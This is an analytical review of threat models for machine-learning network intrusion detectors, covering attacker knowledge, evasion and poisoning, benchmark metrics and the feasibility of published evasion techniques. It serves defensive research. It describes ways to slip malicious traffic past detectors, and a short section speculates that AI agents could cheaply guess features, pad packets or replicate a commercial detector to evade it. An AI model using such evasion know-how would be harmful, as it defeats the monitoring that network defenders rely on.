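# Threat models for machine-learning network intrusion detection: attacker knowledge, fixed attack classes and zero-day claims

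## What does a learned intrusion detector do, and what must its threat model say?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches network traffic and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Older systems compare traffic with handwritten rules. A learned system fits a statistical model to recorded traffic and uses it to judge new traffic. Researchers usually report the result as a score on a public dataset, and the scores are high. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) collects published results, many at 99% or above. The value of such a score depends on assumptions about the attacker and the attacks, which researchers state in a threat model.

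### From packets to an alert

Suppose somebody outside a company is guessing passwords on its SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely. A sensor at the edge of the network copies the packets of each connection. A separate program, the flow exporter, then groups packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Each group is called a flow, and the exporter writes one summary record for it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, lists eleven common fields: those five values plus start time, duration, type of service, packet count, byte count and TCP flags. CICFlowMeter, the exporter behind several popular datasets, computes about 80 features.

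The flow record contains nothing of what the packets carried. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field accepts this limit because encryption hides the content of most traffic, privacy rules restrict reading the rest, and busy links carry too much of it to inspect. So the detector has to recognize password guessing from its traffic pattern, perhaps a short connection with a few small packets in each direction.

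Software next turns the record into a feature vector, the list of numbers that the model takes as input. The choice of features matters. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) dropped addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 82 numbers per flow. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) kept the flow identifier, the ports and the timestamp among its 30 features. In a laboratory recording, the attacks run at scheduled times, so a model given the timestamp may be able to separate attacks from benign traffic by the hour of the day. Both studies rescaled the numbers, using averages and spreads from the training data only, so that a feature in the millions does not swamp one between 0 and 1.

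The model maps the vector to a score, which is higher for flows that look more like attacks, and somebody has to choose the score above which a flow triggers an alert. This threshold is the detector's operating point. Zaro scored 20,000 benign flows set aside for this purpose and put the threshold at the 99th percentile. About 200 of them lie above it, so the target false-positive rate is 1%. An analyst has to look at every alert.

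Most published detectors classify each flow separately, as El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out. This limits them in the password example, because a forgetful employee's failed login and an attacker's guess can produce nearly the same record. The attacker stands out by producing many such records, for example two hundred in an hour.

### Rules, labelled attacks, or benign traffic alone

Snort and Suricata, two widely used systems, work from signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that people wrote in advance. Axelsson (2000) observed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a broader signature catches more variants of an attack but also sets off more false alarms. Axelsson also describes an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on previously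 unknown attacks.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on hand-written signatures. Its developers collect flows known to be benign or malicious and fit a model to tell them apart, commonly a random forest (many decision trees that vote), boosted trees such as XGBoost, or a neural network. A binary classifier labels each flow benign or malicious, while a multiclass one assigns it a number from 0 to C, where 0 means benign and the rest stand for C kinds of attack. The multiclass design shows the closed-set assumption most plainly, because it has no label for a kind of attack that its developers left out.

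A supervised classifier's ability to detect new attacks should be tested case by case. The classifier learns from past attacks, and signatures are also based on past attacks, though the classifier may well generalize further. Papers often credit machine learning in general with the ability to catch new attacks. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes the detection of novel variants as an advantage over signatures.

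Detectors trained on benign traffic alone avoid that dependence. They model normal traffic and score each flow by how badly it fits. Zaro used two of them for comparison. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats flows that end up alone after only a few splits as unusual. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flow's features into a much shorter list, 16 numbers in Zaro's version, and then tries to rebuild the original; a large rebuilding error marks the flow as suspect. Because training includes no attacks, every attack is equally new to such a detector. Rare but harmless behaviour also fits badly, however, and causes false alarms. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) notes that these methods typically raise more false alarms than supervised ones do when attack labels are available.

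### The four parts of a threat model

An attacker is usually defined in three parts: what they know about the model, what they can do, and what they are trying to achieve. *SHERLOC* (2026), a paper on inferring an attacker's properties from observed attacks, gives this definition and traces it to work by Barreno, Huang and others between 2006 and 2011. Intrusion detection needs a fourth part, the population of attacks considered, because port scans, traffic floods, password guessing and slow file theft leave quite different records, and a detector that is excellent on one can be useless on another.

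The overall detection rate is the average of the detection rates for each attack family (a group of related attacks under one label), weighted by that family's share of the attack flows. The overall rate can therefore change when the mix of attacks changes, even if the detector stays the same. Zaro's cleaned copy of CIC-IDS2017, a popular benchmark, contains 282,293 attack flows, of which 266,778 are denial-of-service attacks of various kinds. A detector that caught all of those and missed every other attack would have a detection rate of 94.5%. Missing all 104 web attacks lowers the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

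Even a paper with a careful threat model can leave the attacks being carried out to its description of the dataset. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) has a section on its threat model. The attacker wants malicious flows to pass as benign, knows everything about the model, including its gradients (how the output responds to a small change in each input), and can alter the features using three named methods at several strengths. The paper concedes that these assumptions are generous to the attacker. It specifies which attacks are being carried out only later, under "Dataset", where it says the data cover categories including brute force and denial of service.

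Readers can look up the attack classes in a dataset, but a study's conclusions become doubtful when they extend beyond those classes. The dataset of Raj and colleagues, recorded on a network of internet-connected devices, has 11 attack classes plus benign traffic. Port scans make up more than a third of its 1.23 million flows, while one class, ARP spoofing, has only five flows. Raj and colleagues nonetheless expect their findings to hold across the various threats that such devices face today, and the only support they offer is the variety of attacks in the dataset. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an estimate that public datasets cover 33% of known attacks, which makes such generalizations look rather bold.

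Ahmad and Ahmed, whose paper is about reducing false alarms, fill in the fourth part. Their attacker sends denial-of-service, probing, exploitation or data-theft traffic, has no access to the training data or the model, and follows patterns from "known families and commodity tooling". They justify this restriction by saying that most malicious traffic in practice belongs to known families. That claim is open to dispute, but the restriction makes clear that their detection rates are not evidence about new kinds of attack. A more detailed account of the attacker's power can still leave out which attacks are covered. Apruzzese and colleagues break that power into five elements, from access to the training data to the ability to see the detector's outputs, but none of the five specifies the attacks.

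The attacker can also choose when to act. In evasion, the attacker changes malicious traffic so that a trained detector labels it benign. The password guesser, for example, might pad the packets or wait longer between them. In poisoning, the attacker adds samples to the training data or switches its labels. An intruder can do this without breaking into the training system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe organisations that use their own everyday traffic as the benign examples. An intruder already active on such a network would be supplying some of those examples. Axelsson had the same worry in 2000, that an attacker could gradually accustom an anomaly detector to illegitimate activity. Testing a detector against evasion does not show how it handles poisoning, so a threat model must state which of the two it covers.

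### The benchmark datasets

Five public datasets recur in this literature. Their makers staged both the benign and the malicious traffic in a controlled environment. The class counts below come from Goldschmidt and Chudá and exclude the benign class.

- **KDD99** comes from a 1998 DARPA exercise that emulated an Air Force base. It has 38 attacks in four broad categories: denial of service, probing, gaining access from a remote machine, and raising one's privileges on a machine.
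- **NSL-KDD** is a smaller version of KDD99 without the duplicate records, and has 32 attacks.
- **UNSW-NB15**, from 2015, has nine attack classes, among them backdoors, worms and reconnaissance, in about 2.5 million flows.
- **CIC-IDS2017** covers five working days on a small network and has 14 attack classes, including a botnet and the Heartbleed exploit.
- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** repeats a similar scenario on a cloud network with hundreds of machines. It also has 14 attack classes, in about 16 million flows.

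Papers that count benign traffic as a class, as Campos does, give 10 classes for UNSW-NB15 and 15 for each of the last two datasets. All five datasets have known defects, and corrected versions of the last two exist. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats using any of them as a decision that researchers should justify. None of them is a standard, either. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that 29% of 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 used CIC-IDS2017, the most popular public dataset.

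### What the metrics measure

Each flow in a binary test has one of four outcomes: an attack is flagged (true positive, TP), an attack is missed (false negative, FN), a benign flow is flagged (false positive, FP) or a benign flow is passed (true negative, TN). The common metrics are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

- Detection rate, also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack flows flagged.
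- False-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows wrongly flagged.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are real.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of the two is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows passed. With more than two classes it is the average recall over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

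Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, is not on the list because a detector that never raises an alert has very high accuracy when attacks are rare.

AUROC measures performance across all thresholds instead of at one. To compute it, an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, and measures the area under the curve. That area is the probability that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Zaro treats AUROC as a secondary metric because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 30% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 99% at a 5% rate. If the curve runs straight between those points and its two ends, the AUROC is about 0.97, which looks excellent, but an operator who can tolerate only the 1%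 rate would miss 70% of attack flows.

### Why most alerts can be false

On a network with 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 990 of the attack flows. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,000 flows, which is 99,990. The analysts would get 100,980 alerts a day, and under 1% of them would be attacks.

The same detector looks fine on a benchmark. Campos gives the ratio of benign to attack flows in UNSW-NB15 as roughly seven to one, and the first column of figures uses that ratio.

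| Metric | 7 benign flows per attack flow | 9,999 benign flows per attack flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 99% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 93.4% | 0.98% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Precision and F1 fall sharply because they depend on how common attacks are, and a benchmark's makers choose that proportion when they build it. The other three metrics don't change with the proportion of attacks, so they transfer more easily between networks, but they don't measure the analyst's workload. For half the alerts on this network to be real attacks, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 1 in 10,000.

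The argument is Axelsson's. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real, which Axelsson called the Bayesian detection rate and which is the same thing as precision:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. With 70% detection, the share falls only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to have stopped caring about alarms by then. Axelsson called the underlying frequencies subjective, and no experiment at the time had measured how many false alarms a security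 officer would tolerate. The problem persists with better models. Ahmad and Ahmed open their 2026 paper with an example in which a 1% false-positive rate on 10 million benign flows a day produces some 100,000 false alerts.

A measured false-positive rate also holds only for benign traffic like that in the test. In the DARPA evaluation, false alarms did not rise when the test included new attacks. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had not also varied the background traffic between training and testing.

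Axelsson left open the question of what counts as a single thing to detect. The 1,000 attack flows in the example might be 1,000 separate attempts or one noisy port scan. If they are one scan, a single true alert may be enough, and the other 989 alerts add little. If 999 of them are a scan and the last is the theft of a password file, a detector can miss the theft and still have a detection rate of 99.9%.

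## What can an attacker know about the detector?

An intruder trying to keep guessing passwords without raising an alert would want to know which features the detector uses, where its threshold lies and whether the last attempt triggered it. Papers usually describe this knowledge with a single label. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing of its internals. Many papers still allow the black-box attacker to send traffic to the detector and see how it classifies each piece, which researchers call oracle access.

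The labels are coarse, since grey-box covers both an attacker who stole half the training data and one who guessed that the detector looks at connection length, although the theft is far harder than the guess. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore split the attacker's power into five elements and ask how a real intruder would get each of them. They assume the intruder already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay there unnoticed. Their judgements of feasibility are informed opinion, based on how organisations deploy detectors and not on measurements of break-ins.

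### Five kinds of power

An attacker who can read the training data can train a similar detector and practise on it, and one who can write to the data can poison it. If the organisation built its detector in-house, the data sit on one of its own machines, and an intruder could in principle find that machine and copy them. Apruzzese and colleagues think this unlikely, because organisations restrict access to such a machine or put it on a separate part of the network. With a commercial detector, the intruder would have to break into the vendor, which is even less likely but would be more rewarding, since the intruder could then go after every customer of the product.

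An intruder whose own traffic feeds the training data, as in the earlier poisoning example, can plant samples without direct access to that data. The paper calls this infeasible without read access, because the attacker can't be sure the detector ever trained on the planted samples. This seems too strong. The uncertainty makes the attack unreliable, but an intruder who is already on the network may need little effort to try it.

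An attacker who knows the detector's features knows what to change. If the detector uses the duration of connections, the attacker can make them longer or shorter. Apruzzese and colleagues consider partial knowledge of the features realistic. It requires no theft, because detectors all work from packets or flow records and their feature sets overlap, so an expert can guess that duration and byte counts are probably included. Full knowledge is much harder to get. Even an attacker who steals the training data may not get it, because an organisation may store raw packets and compute the features only just before training. Apruzzese and colleagues also consider complete ignorance of the features unlikely. They don't distinguish here between in-house and commercial detectors.

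An attacker who has the trained model can see exactly where it draws the boundary between benign and malicious traffic. But the model runs on a machine that only administrators and a few selected devices can reach. An intruder who reached that machine would still have to read the code, which a vendor may ship in unreadable form and an in-house team may keep on another machine. The paper calls such access unrealistic for in-house detectors and even more so for commercial ones. It excludes attackers who alter the detector directly, since anybody with that much control has simpler ways to reach their goals than disguising traffic.

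An attacker with oracle access, meaning the ability to send traffic to the detector and see its verdicts, can adjust malicious traffic until it passes. Alternatively, the attacker can use the verdicts to train an imitation of the detector (a surrogate model) and develop the evasion against that model. But each query is itself suspicious traffic, so the attacker has to send few queries and spread them out, possibly over days or weeks, in case another defence detects them. The verdicts are also hard to see, because a NIDS reports to an administrator's console and an intruder learns of an alert only when the defenders visibly react.

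Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could still learn the detector's verdicts. Some organisations connect the detector to a system that automatically blocks suspicious traffic, and an attacker who knows this can check which connections got through. The attacker could also break into the detector's console or logs, though this is unlikely. If the target uses a commercial product, the attacker can buy the same product and query it privately, without limit. An organisation that buys a detector therefore hides the training data and model better than one that builds its own, but makes verdicts easier to obtain. The attacker still has to find out which product the target uses, pay for it and imitate the target's network, and Apruzzese and colleagues expect only skilled and highly motivated attackers to do so.

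The last element, depth of manipulation, is whether the attacker changes real traffic (the problem space) or the numbers the model reads (the feature space). Anyone who controls a machine can make it pause between packets, but editing the duration in a flow record after the exporter has written it requires control of the detector's software. The paper ranks attacks that work only this way among the least realistic.

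### The most realistic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues combine the five judgements to describe an attacker who changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. They think people of average skill could mount such attacks at low cost.

An attacker who knows only some of the features a detector uses can still greatly reduce its detection rate. In a 2019 experiment, Aiken and Scott-Hayward trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and gave the attacker only a partial list of features. The attacker altered packet contents and lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

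Apruzzese and colleagues rate two other experiments as less feasible. In 2019, Wu and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to pad the packets of a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), letting it see the detector's verdicts. It evaded detection in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues find so few queries plausible because they would probably not prompt an investigation, but the attacker would still need a way to see the verdicts. The other experiment, by Li and colleagues in 2018, gave the attacker the complete training set and the ability to add samples to it. Accuracy fell from over 95% to nearly 50%, but Apruzzese and colleagues call the scenario unrealistic. The three experiments used different data and detectors, so the drops are a poor measure of how much each extra power helps an attacker.

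### What papers assumed up to March 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues also surveyed the attacks published by March 2021. Their table has 38 entries, one per attack scenario, so a paper with two scenarios appears twice. The counts below are of entries.

| Assumption | Entries (of 38) |
| --- | --- |
| Full knowledge of both the features and the model | 17 |
| Unlimited queries to the detector | 7 |
| A limited number of queries, from tens to hundreds | 5 |
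| Changes made in feature space | 33 |
| Changes made to real traffic | 5 |
| Poisoning instead of evasion | 4 |

Only the entry for Aiken and Scott-Hayward matches the most realistic attacker on every element. Thirteen entries used the old KDD99 data. The work became somewhat more realistic over time, as all the entries with a limited number of queries, and all those that changed real traffic, date from 2019 or later.

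These counts describe what researchers chose to test. The 17 white-box results can still be useful to a developer who wants to know how a detector fares against an attacker who knows everything about it. However, they don't predict what intruders will do. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that the large number of successful attacks in print could persuade defenders that learned detectors are unreliable in general.

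### What "black-box" allows

More recent papers often describe their attacker as black-box, but the term covers quite different amounts of knowledge about the detector, so it does not guarantee the realism that the survey asked for. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed evasion papers published since 2022 and found that practical threat models were still rare. They classed the three attacks they judged most practical as completely black-box.

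In a 2024 paper by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, the attacker adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to certain packets to try to evade detection. The attacker knows nothing about the model and never finds out whether the padding helped.

A 2025 attack by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini relies on side channels, which are indirect signs of what the detector is doing, such as response times, processor use and dropped packets. The attacker gradually changes the traffic and looks for shifts in these signs. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that the signs also vary with network load and hardware. It is also unclear how an outsider would observe them, since a detector that works on a copy of the traffic does not delay the original, and processor use is measured on the defender's own machine.

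Debicha and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker never queries the detector. Their attacker trains surrogate models on traffic sniffed from infected machines, then changes the duration, packet counts and byte counts of botnet traffic until the surrogates classify it as benign. But in the experiment, the attacker has half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy reasonably object that nobody gets that much labelled data by sniffing. In the five-element model, having half of the training data would count as read access to it, which is one of the hardest powers to obtain.

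A defence paper from the same group as the side-channel attack allows the attacker still more. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) give the attacker no access to the model, its training data or its confidence scores. But the attacker may observe the detector's decision, malicious or benign, or infer it from signs such as delay. The threat model lists these very different powers as alternatives. It also sets no numerical limit on queries, requiring only that the attacker avoid large-scale or aggressive behaviour. One of the attacks they test searches for the decision boundary by repeated adjustment, which they say often needs many queries.

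In industrial control, detection can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural-network detectors on equipment that mixes liquids, with an attacker who tries to disturb the process unnoticed. The black-box attacker does not know the detector's architecture, parameters or features. The grey-box attacker has partial information, which "may include public features or certain system details", and the white-box attacker knows everything. When the attacker used the stealthier of two strategies, the detection rate was 69% to 70% against the black-box attacker, 28% to 37% against the grey-box one and at most 0.1% against the white-box one. Roughly half of the alerts in the black-box test were false, so even its detection rates make the detectors look better than they were.

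The grey-box definition could cover anything from a product name to a list of features, so a defender cannot use it to decide which secret is worth protecting. The black-box definition does not mention feedback, yet the attacker in the experiment first refined its behaviour by testing it against detectors in a sandbox. Pasikhani and colleagues then ran the final test against new detectors with different features, which makes the result more convincing, although a real intruder would have to build that sandbox.

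| "Black-box" attacker | Feedback | Other help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding, 2024 | None | None |
| Surrogate for botnet traffic, 2023 | None | Half of the training data |
| Side-channel probing, 2025 | Inferred from timing, processor use and dropped packets | Long access to the network |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Decisions, or signs of them, with no stated limit on queries | None stated |
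| Pasikhani and colleagues | Practice against sandboxed detectors | Access to the control equipment or its communications |

elShehaby and Matrawy would withhold the label from anyone who knows the detector's features or how it computes them. That would tidy up the vocabulary, but an attacker who guesses the features correctly would still be hard to place. It seems more useful to drop the single word and state how many queries the attacker gets, what each one returns and how often the answer is wrong. "Fifty connections a day, and for each one whether it got through" would be enough for another researcher to repeat the test.

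Some papers state what the attacker knows but never use that assumption in their experiments. Corsini, Yang and Apruzzese (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, assume an intruder who has no information about the defences, not even which datasets trained the detector. Their experiments compare two kinds of neural network on recorded traffic and include no attempts at evasion. The assumption is harmless there, but the scores, like those of Ahmad and Ahmed with their non-adaptive attacker, are not evidence that the detectors resist evasion. One of the three also co-wrote the five-element paper from the same year, which describes as unlikely an attacker who knows nothing about the features.

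### Which attacks are practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy, whose study first came out in 2023, organise the question as an attack tree. The goal, evading the detector, is at the top. Below it are the conditions for reaching the goal, some of them alternatives and others needed together, and the lowest branches are the things an attacker would actually have to obtain.

The tree first divides into changing the features directly and changing the packets. To change the features, the attacker needs access to the feature vector, knowledge of which features can be altered, and current knowledge of the model, from an insider or from queries. In this analysis, access to the feature vector is the decisive obstacle, since an outsider has no normal way to reach it. Changing packets avoids that obstacle, but the altered packets must still be valid network traffic and carry out the attack. The attacker also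 has to predict how the changes will affect the features, so most of the difficulties of the other branch return.

The paper rates the lowest branches as questionable or somewhat feasible. The three somewhat feasible routes are making random changes, querying through a side channel, and building a surrogate from up-to-date knowledge of the training data. The three attacks described above use these routes, but the paper identifies a problem with each route. Random padding, for example, can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

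A tree like this makes an argument easy to inspect because a critic can dispute a single branch, but the marks are still opinions. elShehaby and Matrawy list knowledge of the training data among the more promising routes, while Apruzzese and colleagues consider reliable access to it unrealistic. Neither paper settles this with measurements, and the answer probably differs between a bank with a separate security network and a small firm that trained its detector on a public dataset.

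### What retraining does to an attack

Network traffic changes over time, so operators have reason to retrain their detectors regularly. Retraining could also hinder evasion. If an attacker needs a day or two to prepare, the model they studied may no longer be in use by the time they attack.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested the idea on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They built three detectors: a fully connected neural network, a convolutional neural network (which slides small filters along its input) and a linear support vector machine, which separates benign from malicious with a flat boundary. They retrained the detectors daily over three days, each time on a random sample of all the data so far. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples. The attacker had white-box access and worked in feature space, using the model's gradients to find small changes that would mislead it. The gradients always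 came from the first day, called day n.

The table gives detection rates under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error.

| Detector | Before the attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
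| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Old gradients clearly worked less well than fresh ones, but the protection was incomplete. The fully connected network still missed about 14% of attack flows on the last day, when the protection was slightly weaker than on the day before.

The convolutional network still caught 92% of the malicious flows on day n, although its accuracy dropped to 58%. The researchers had altered the whole test set, including benign flows, and most of the lost accuracy came from benign flows that the detector now flagged. These false alarms may annoy an analyst, but they aren't evasion. The support vector machine recovered so completely that the result is puzzling and deserves a replication. It went from catching nothing to matching its pre-attack score to three decimal places, on both later days and under all three attack methods in the study.

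elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately chose a strong attacker and a very simple form of retraining. They reason that if this retraining blunts an attacker with full access, it should hold up well against weaker ones. The inference is weak because the attacker has full access only to a model that the operator has since replaced. An attacker who could read the old model's gradients might also be able to read the new model's, and the experiment does not include that attacker. Weaker attackers may not depend on the model at all. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to random padding, which they consider the most practical attack. The experiment therefore supports retraining mainly against the kind of attack they think intruders are least likely to use. Retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the training data, which the experiment did not test.

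### Is evasion too much trouble?

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that evasion was a smaller practical problem than it seemed. Exploiting the specifics of a machine-learning system takes considerable effort, time and expertise, and most attackers go after whatever they find vulnerable. They concluded that in many environments the risk of a sophisticated evasion defeating an anomaly detector is small, and that researchers should deal with the other obstacles to using machine learning first.

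This has held up rather well for attacks that compute gradients. The feasibility judgements of Apruzzese and colleagues support it, and elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2022 position paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, by researchers from industry and academia who could not identify a real attacker who did. Failing to find such attackers is weak evidence, because a successful evasion leaves no alert.

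The argument gives much less reason to rule out simple evasion, since random padding takes hardly any skill. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attacker needed only a partial list of features to get about 30% of the attacks past the detector. The position paper also argues that real attackers evade learned models by simple means. This does not contradict Sommer and Paxson, who wrote about sophisticated evasion, but their conclusion does not extend to evasion in general.

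Studying a detector can also be worth the effort if the results can be used against many victims. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2016 study of the phishing filter in Google Chrome. Anyone could install the browser, visit a page they had made and see whether a warning appeared, so the researchers had unlimited oracle access. They worked out which algorithm the filter used and which features mattered most, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. An attacker who had done the same could have used the result against every user of the filter. A detector on a company's own server is harder to query, but a widely sold commercial NIDS has some of the same weakness. An attacker who doesn't care which customer they break into may therefore find the effort worthwhile, which weakens the assumption that indiscriminate attackers won't try.

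### Would AI agents change the cost?

Sommer and Paxson were thinking of human effort. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, might supply the time and some of the expertise at lower cost, but this is conjecture. None of the evasion experiments described above used such an agent, so their results can't be used to estimate how often one could get malicious traffic past a trained detector, or what that would cost.

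Cheaper labour would help with some of the five powers more than others. An agent could plausibly guess likely features from published work, write the code that pads packets, or spread its queries over several weeks. It could also set up a purchased detector in a replica of the target's network, which is the expensive part of getting an oracle for a commercial product. But if an in-house detector reports only to its administrators, an agent can't see the alerts and so lacks feedback just as a human intruder would, and sending more queries makes detection by other defences more likely. The cost premise therefore looks weakest for commercial detectors, where an attacker can practise in private and then use what they learn against many customers.

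## Does a test against a fully informed attacker cover the others?

A developer can't test a detector against every attacker, and many researchers test only against one who knows everything about the detector. An attacker who has the model's parameters can ignore them, and so can do at least as much as one who lacks them. If the detector catches the fully informed attacker, it should also catch a password guesser who knows nothing about it.

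Raj and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, writing that models which withstand white-box attacks "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". elShehaby and Matrawy rely on a milder version in their "no-defense" study. They call the full access they give the attacker highly unrealistic, and reason that a detector which withstands it can only be more valuable in practice.

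The argument is sound under two conditions. The test must allow every change the weaker attackers could make, and it must find the most damaging change it allows. Tests of intrusion detectors often meet neither condition.

### The upper-bound argument

Let x be the feature vector of an attack flow and s(x) the detector's score for it. The detector raises an alert when s(x) is at or above a threshold t. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the test allows, including x itself. The attacker's best choice is the version with the lowest score:

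m(x, A) = minimum of s(x′) over all x′ in A(x)

If m(x, A) ≥ t, the detector catches this flow whichever allowed change the attacker makes. The worst-case detection rate, R(A), is the share of attack flows for which this is true.

A weaker attacker chooses from another set, B(x). If B(x) lies inside A(x) for every flow, the minimum over B(x) can't be lower than the minimum over A(x), so R(B) ≥ R(A). The detection rate against the stronger attacker is therefore a lower bound on the detection rate against any such weaker attacker.

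These formulas don't include the attacker's knowledge. The minimum is the same for any two attackers who are allowed the same changes, and knowledge only helps them find it. The label "white-box" therefore describes how a tester searched but doesn't specify which changes the tester allowed.

Testers rarely compute the minimum score. They run an attack that returns an allowed version scoring at or above that minimum, so the detection rate they measure, M, is at least R(A). R(B) is also at least R(A), but either M or R(B) could be the larger. Suppose a white-box test measures 95% detection when the true worst case is 60%. A less informed attacker with a better search could reduce detection to 70% using only changes that the test allowed.

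### Feature space and problem space

The set A(x) contains feature vectors, but a real attacker sends packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how the two are related. Its experiments are on Android malware, but the framework is general. A feature mapping turns a real object into a vector, and in a NIDS the flow exporter does most of this conversion. The mapping is easy to compute but usually can't be reversed, because many packet sequences produce the same record and some vectors match no packet sequence.

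A flow that carries 5,000 bytes in 2 seconds has a rate of 2,500 bytes per second. An attack in feature space can double the duration and leave the other numbers unchanged, but the new record is then inconsistent, because 5,000 bytes in 4 seconds is 1,250 bytes per second.

| Change | Bytes | Duration | Bytes per second | Possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,000 | 2 s | 2,500 | Yes |
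| Double the duration only | 5,000 | 4 s | 2,500 | No, the rate must be 1,250 |
| Double the duration, recalculate the rate | 5,000 | 4 s | 1,250 | Yes |
| Double the duration and the bytes | 10,000 | 4 s | 2,500 | Yes, if the attacker sends 5,000 more bytes |

Some researchers keep the features arithmetically consistent when an attack changes them. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) sorts the features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into those the attacker changes directly, those that depend on them, and those that must stay fixed. It recalculates the dependent features after each change.

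An altered flow can fail as an attack even if its feature values are consistent with each other. The survey *SoK* (2023) gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The attacker's packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. An evasion method might change the shortest and longest gaps to 22 and 28 seconds, and the attack would still work. It might change them to 18 and 32, which is a possible flow, but the server would close the connection during the longest gap. Or it might change them to 26 and 24, which is impossible because the shortest gap would be longer than the longest. If all three versions evade the detector, a test in feature space counts three successful evasions, although only the first is a working attack.

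Pierazzi and colleagues group the requirements on a real attack into four constraints. Their terms apply to the password guesser as follows.

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. The guesser can pad packets or wait, but can't directly set the size of the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does its job. The server must still receive a valid login attempt.
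- **Plausibility** means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives whatever automatic processing comes before the model. If a gateway strips the padding, the detector never sees it.

In the paper's extended version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) list "absent artifacts" in place of the last constraint.

Meeting these constraints usually changes features the attacker didn't mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, padding that raises the average packet length also raises the total bytes and the byte rate. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't work them out in advance.

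Real attacks are still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of an Android malware classifier and built working malicious apps that evaded it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

### An allowed set can be too large and too small

The upper-bound argument still holds when the test includes impossible records. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can succeed only if a successful attack also exists in feature space, under constraints that reflect what real objects can look like. If no vector in the allowed set evades the detector, then no real flow whose record lies in that set does either. Impossible records only make the test harsher than it needs to be. The converse, that a successful attack in feature space implies a successful real one, requires an attacker who can produce every allowed vector with real traffic, and the byte-rate example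 shows that a network attacker often can't.

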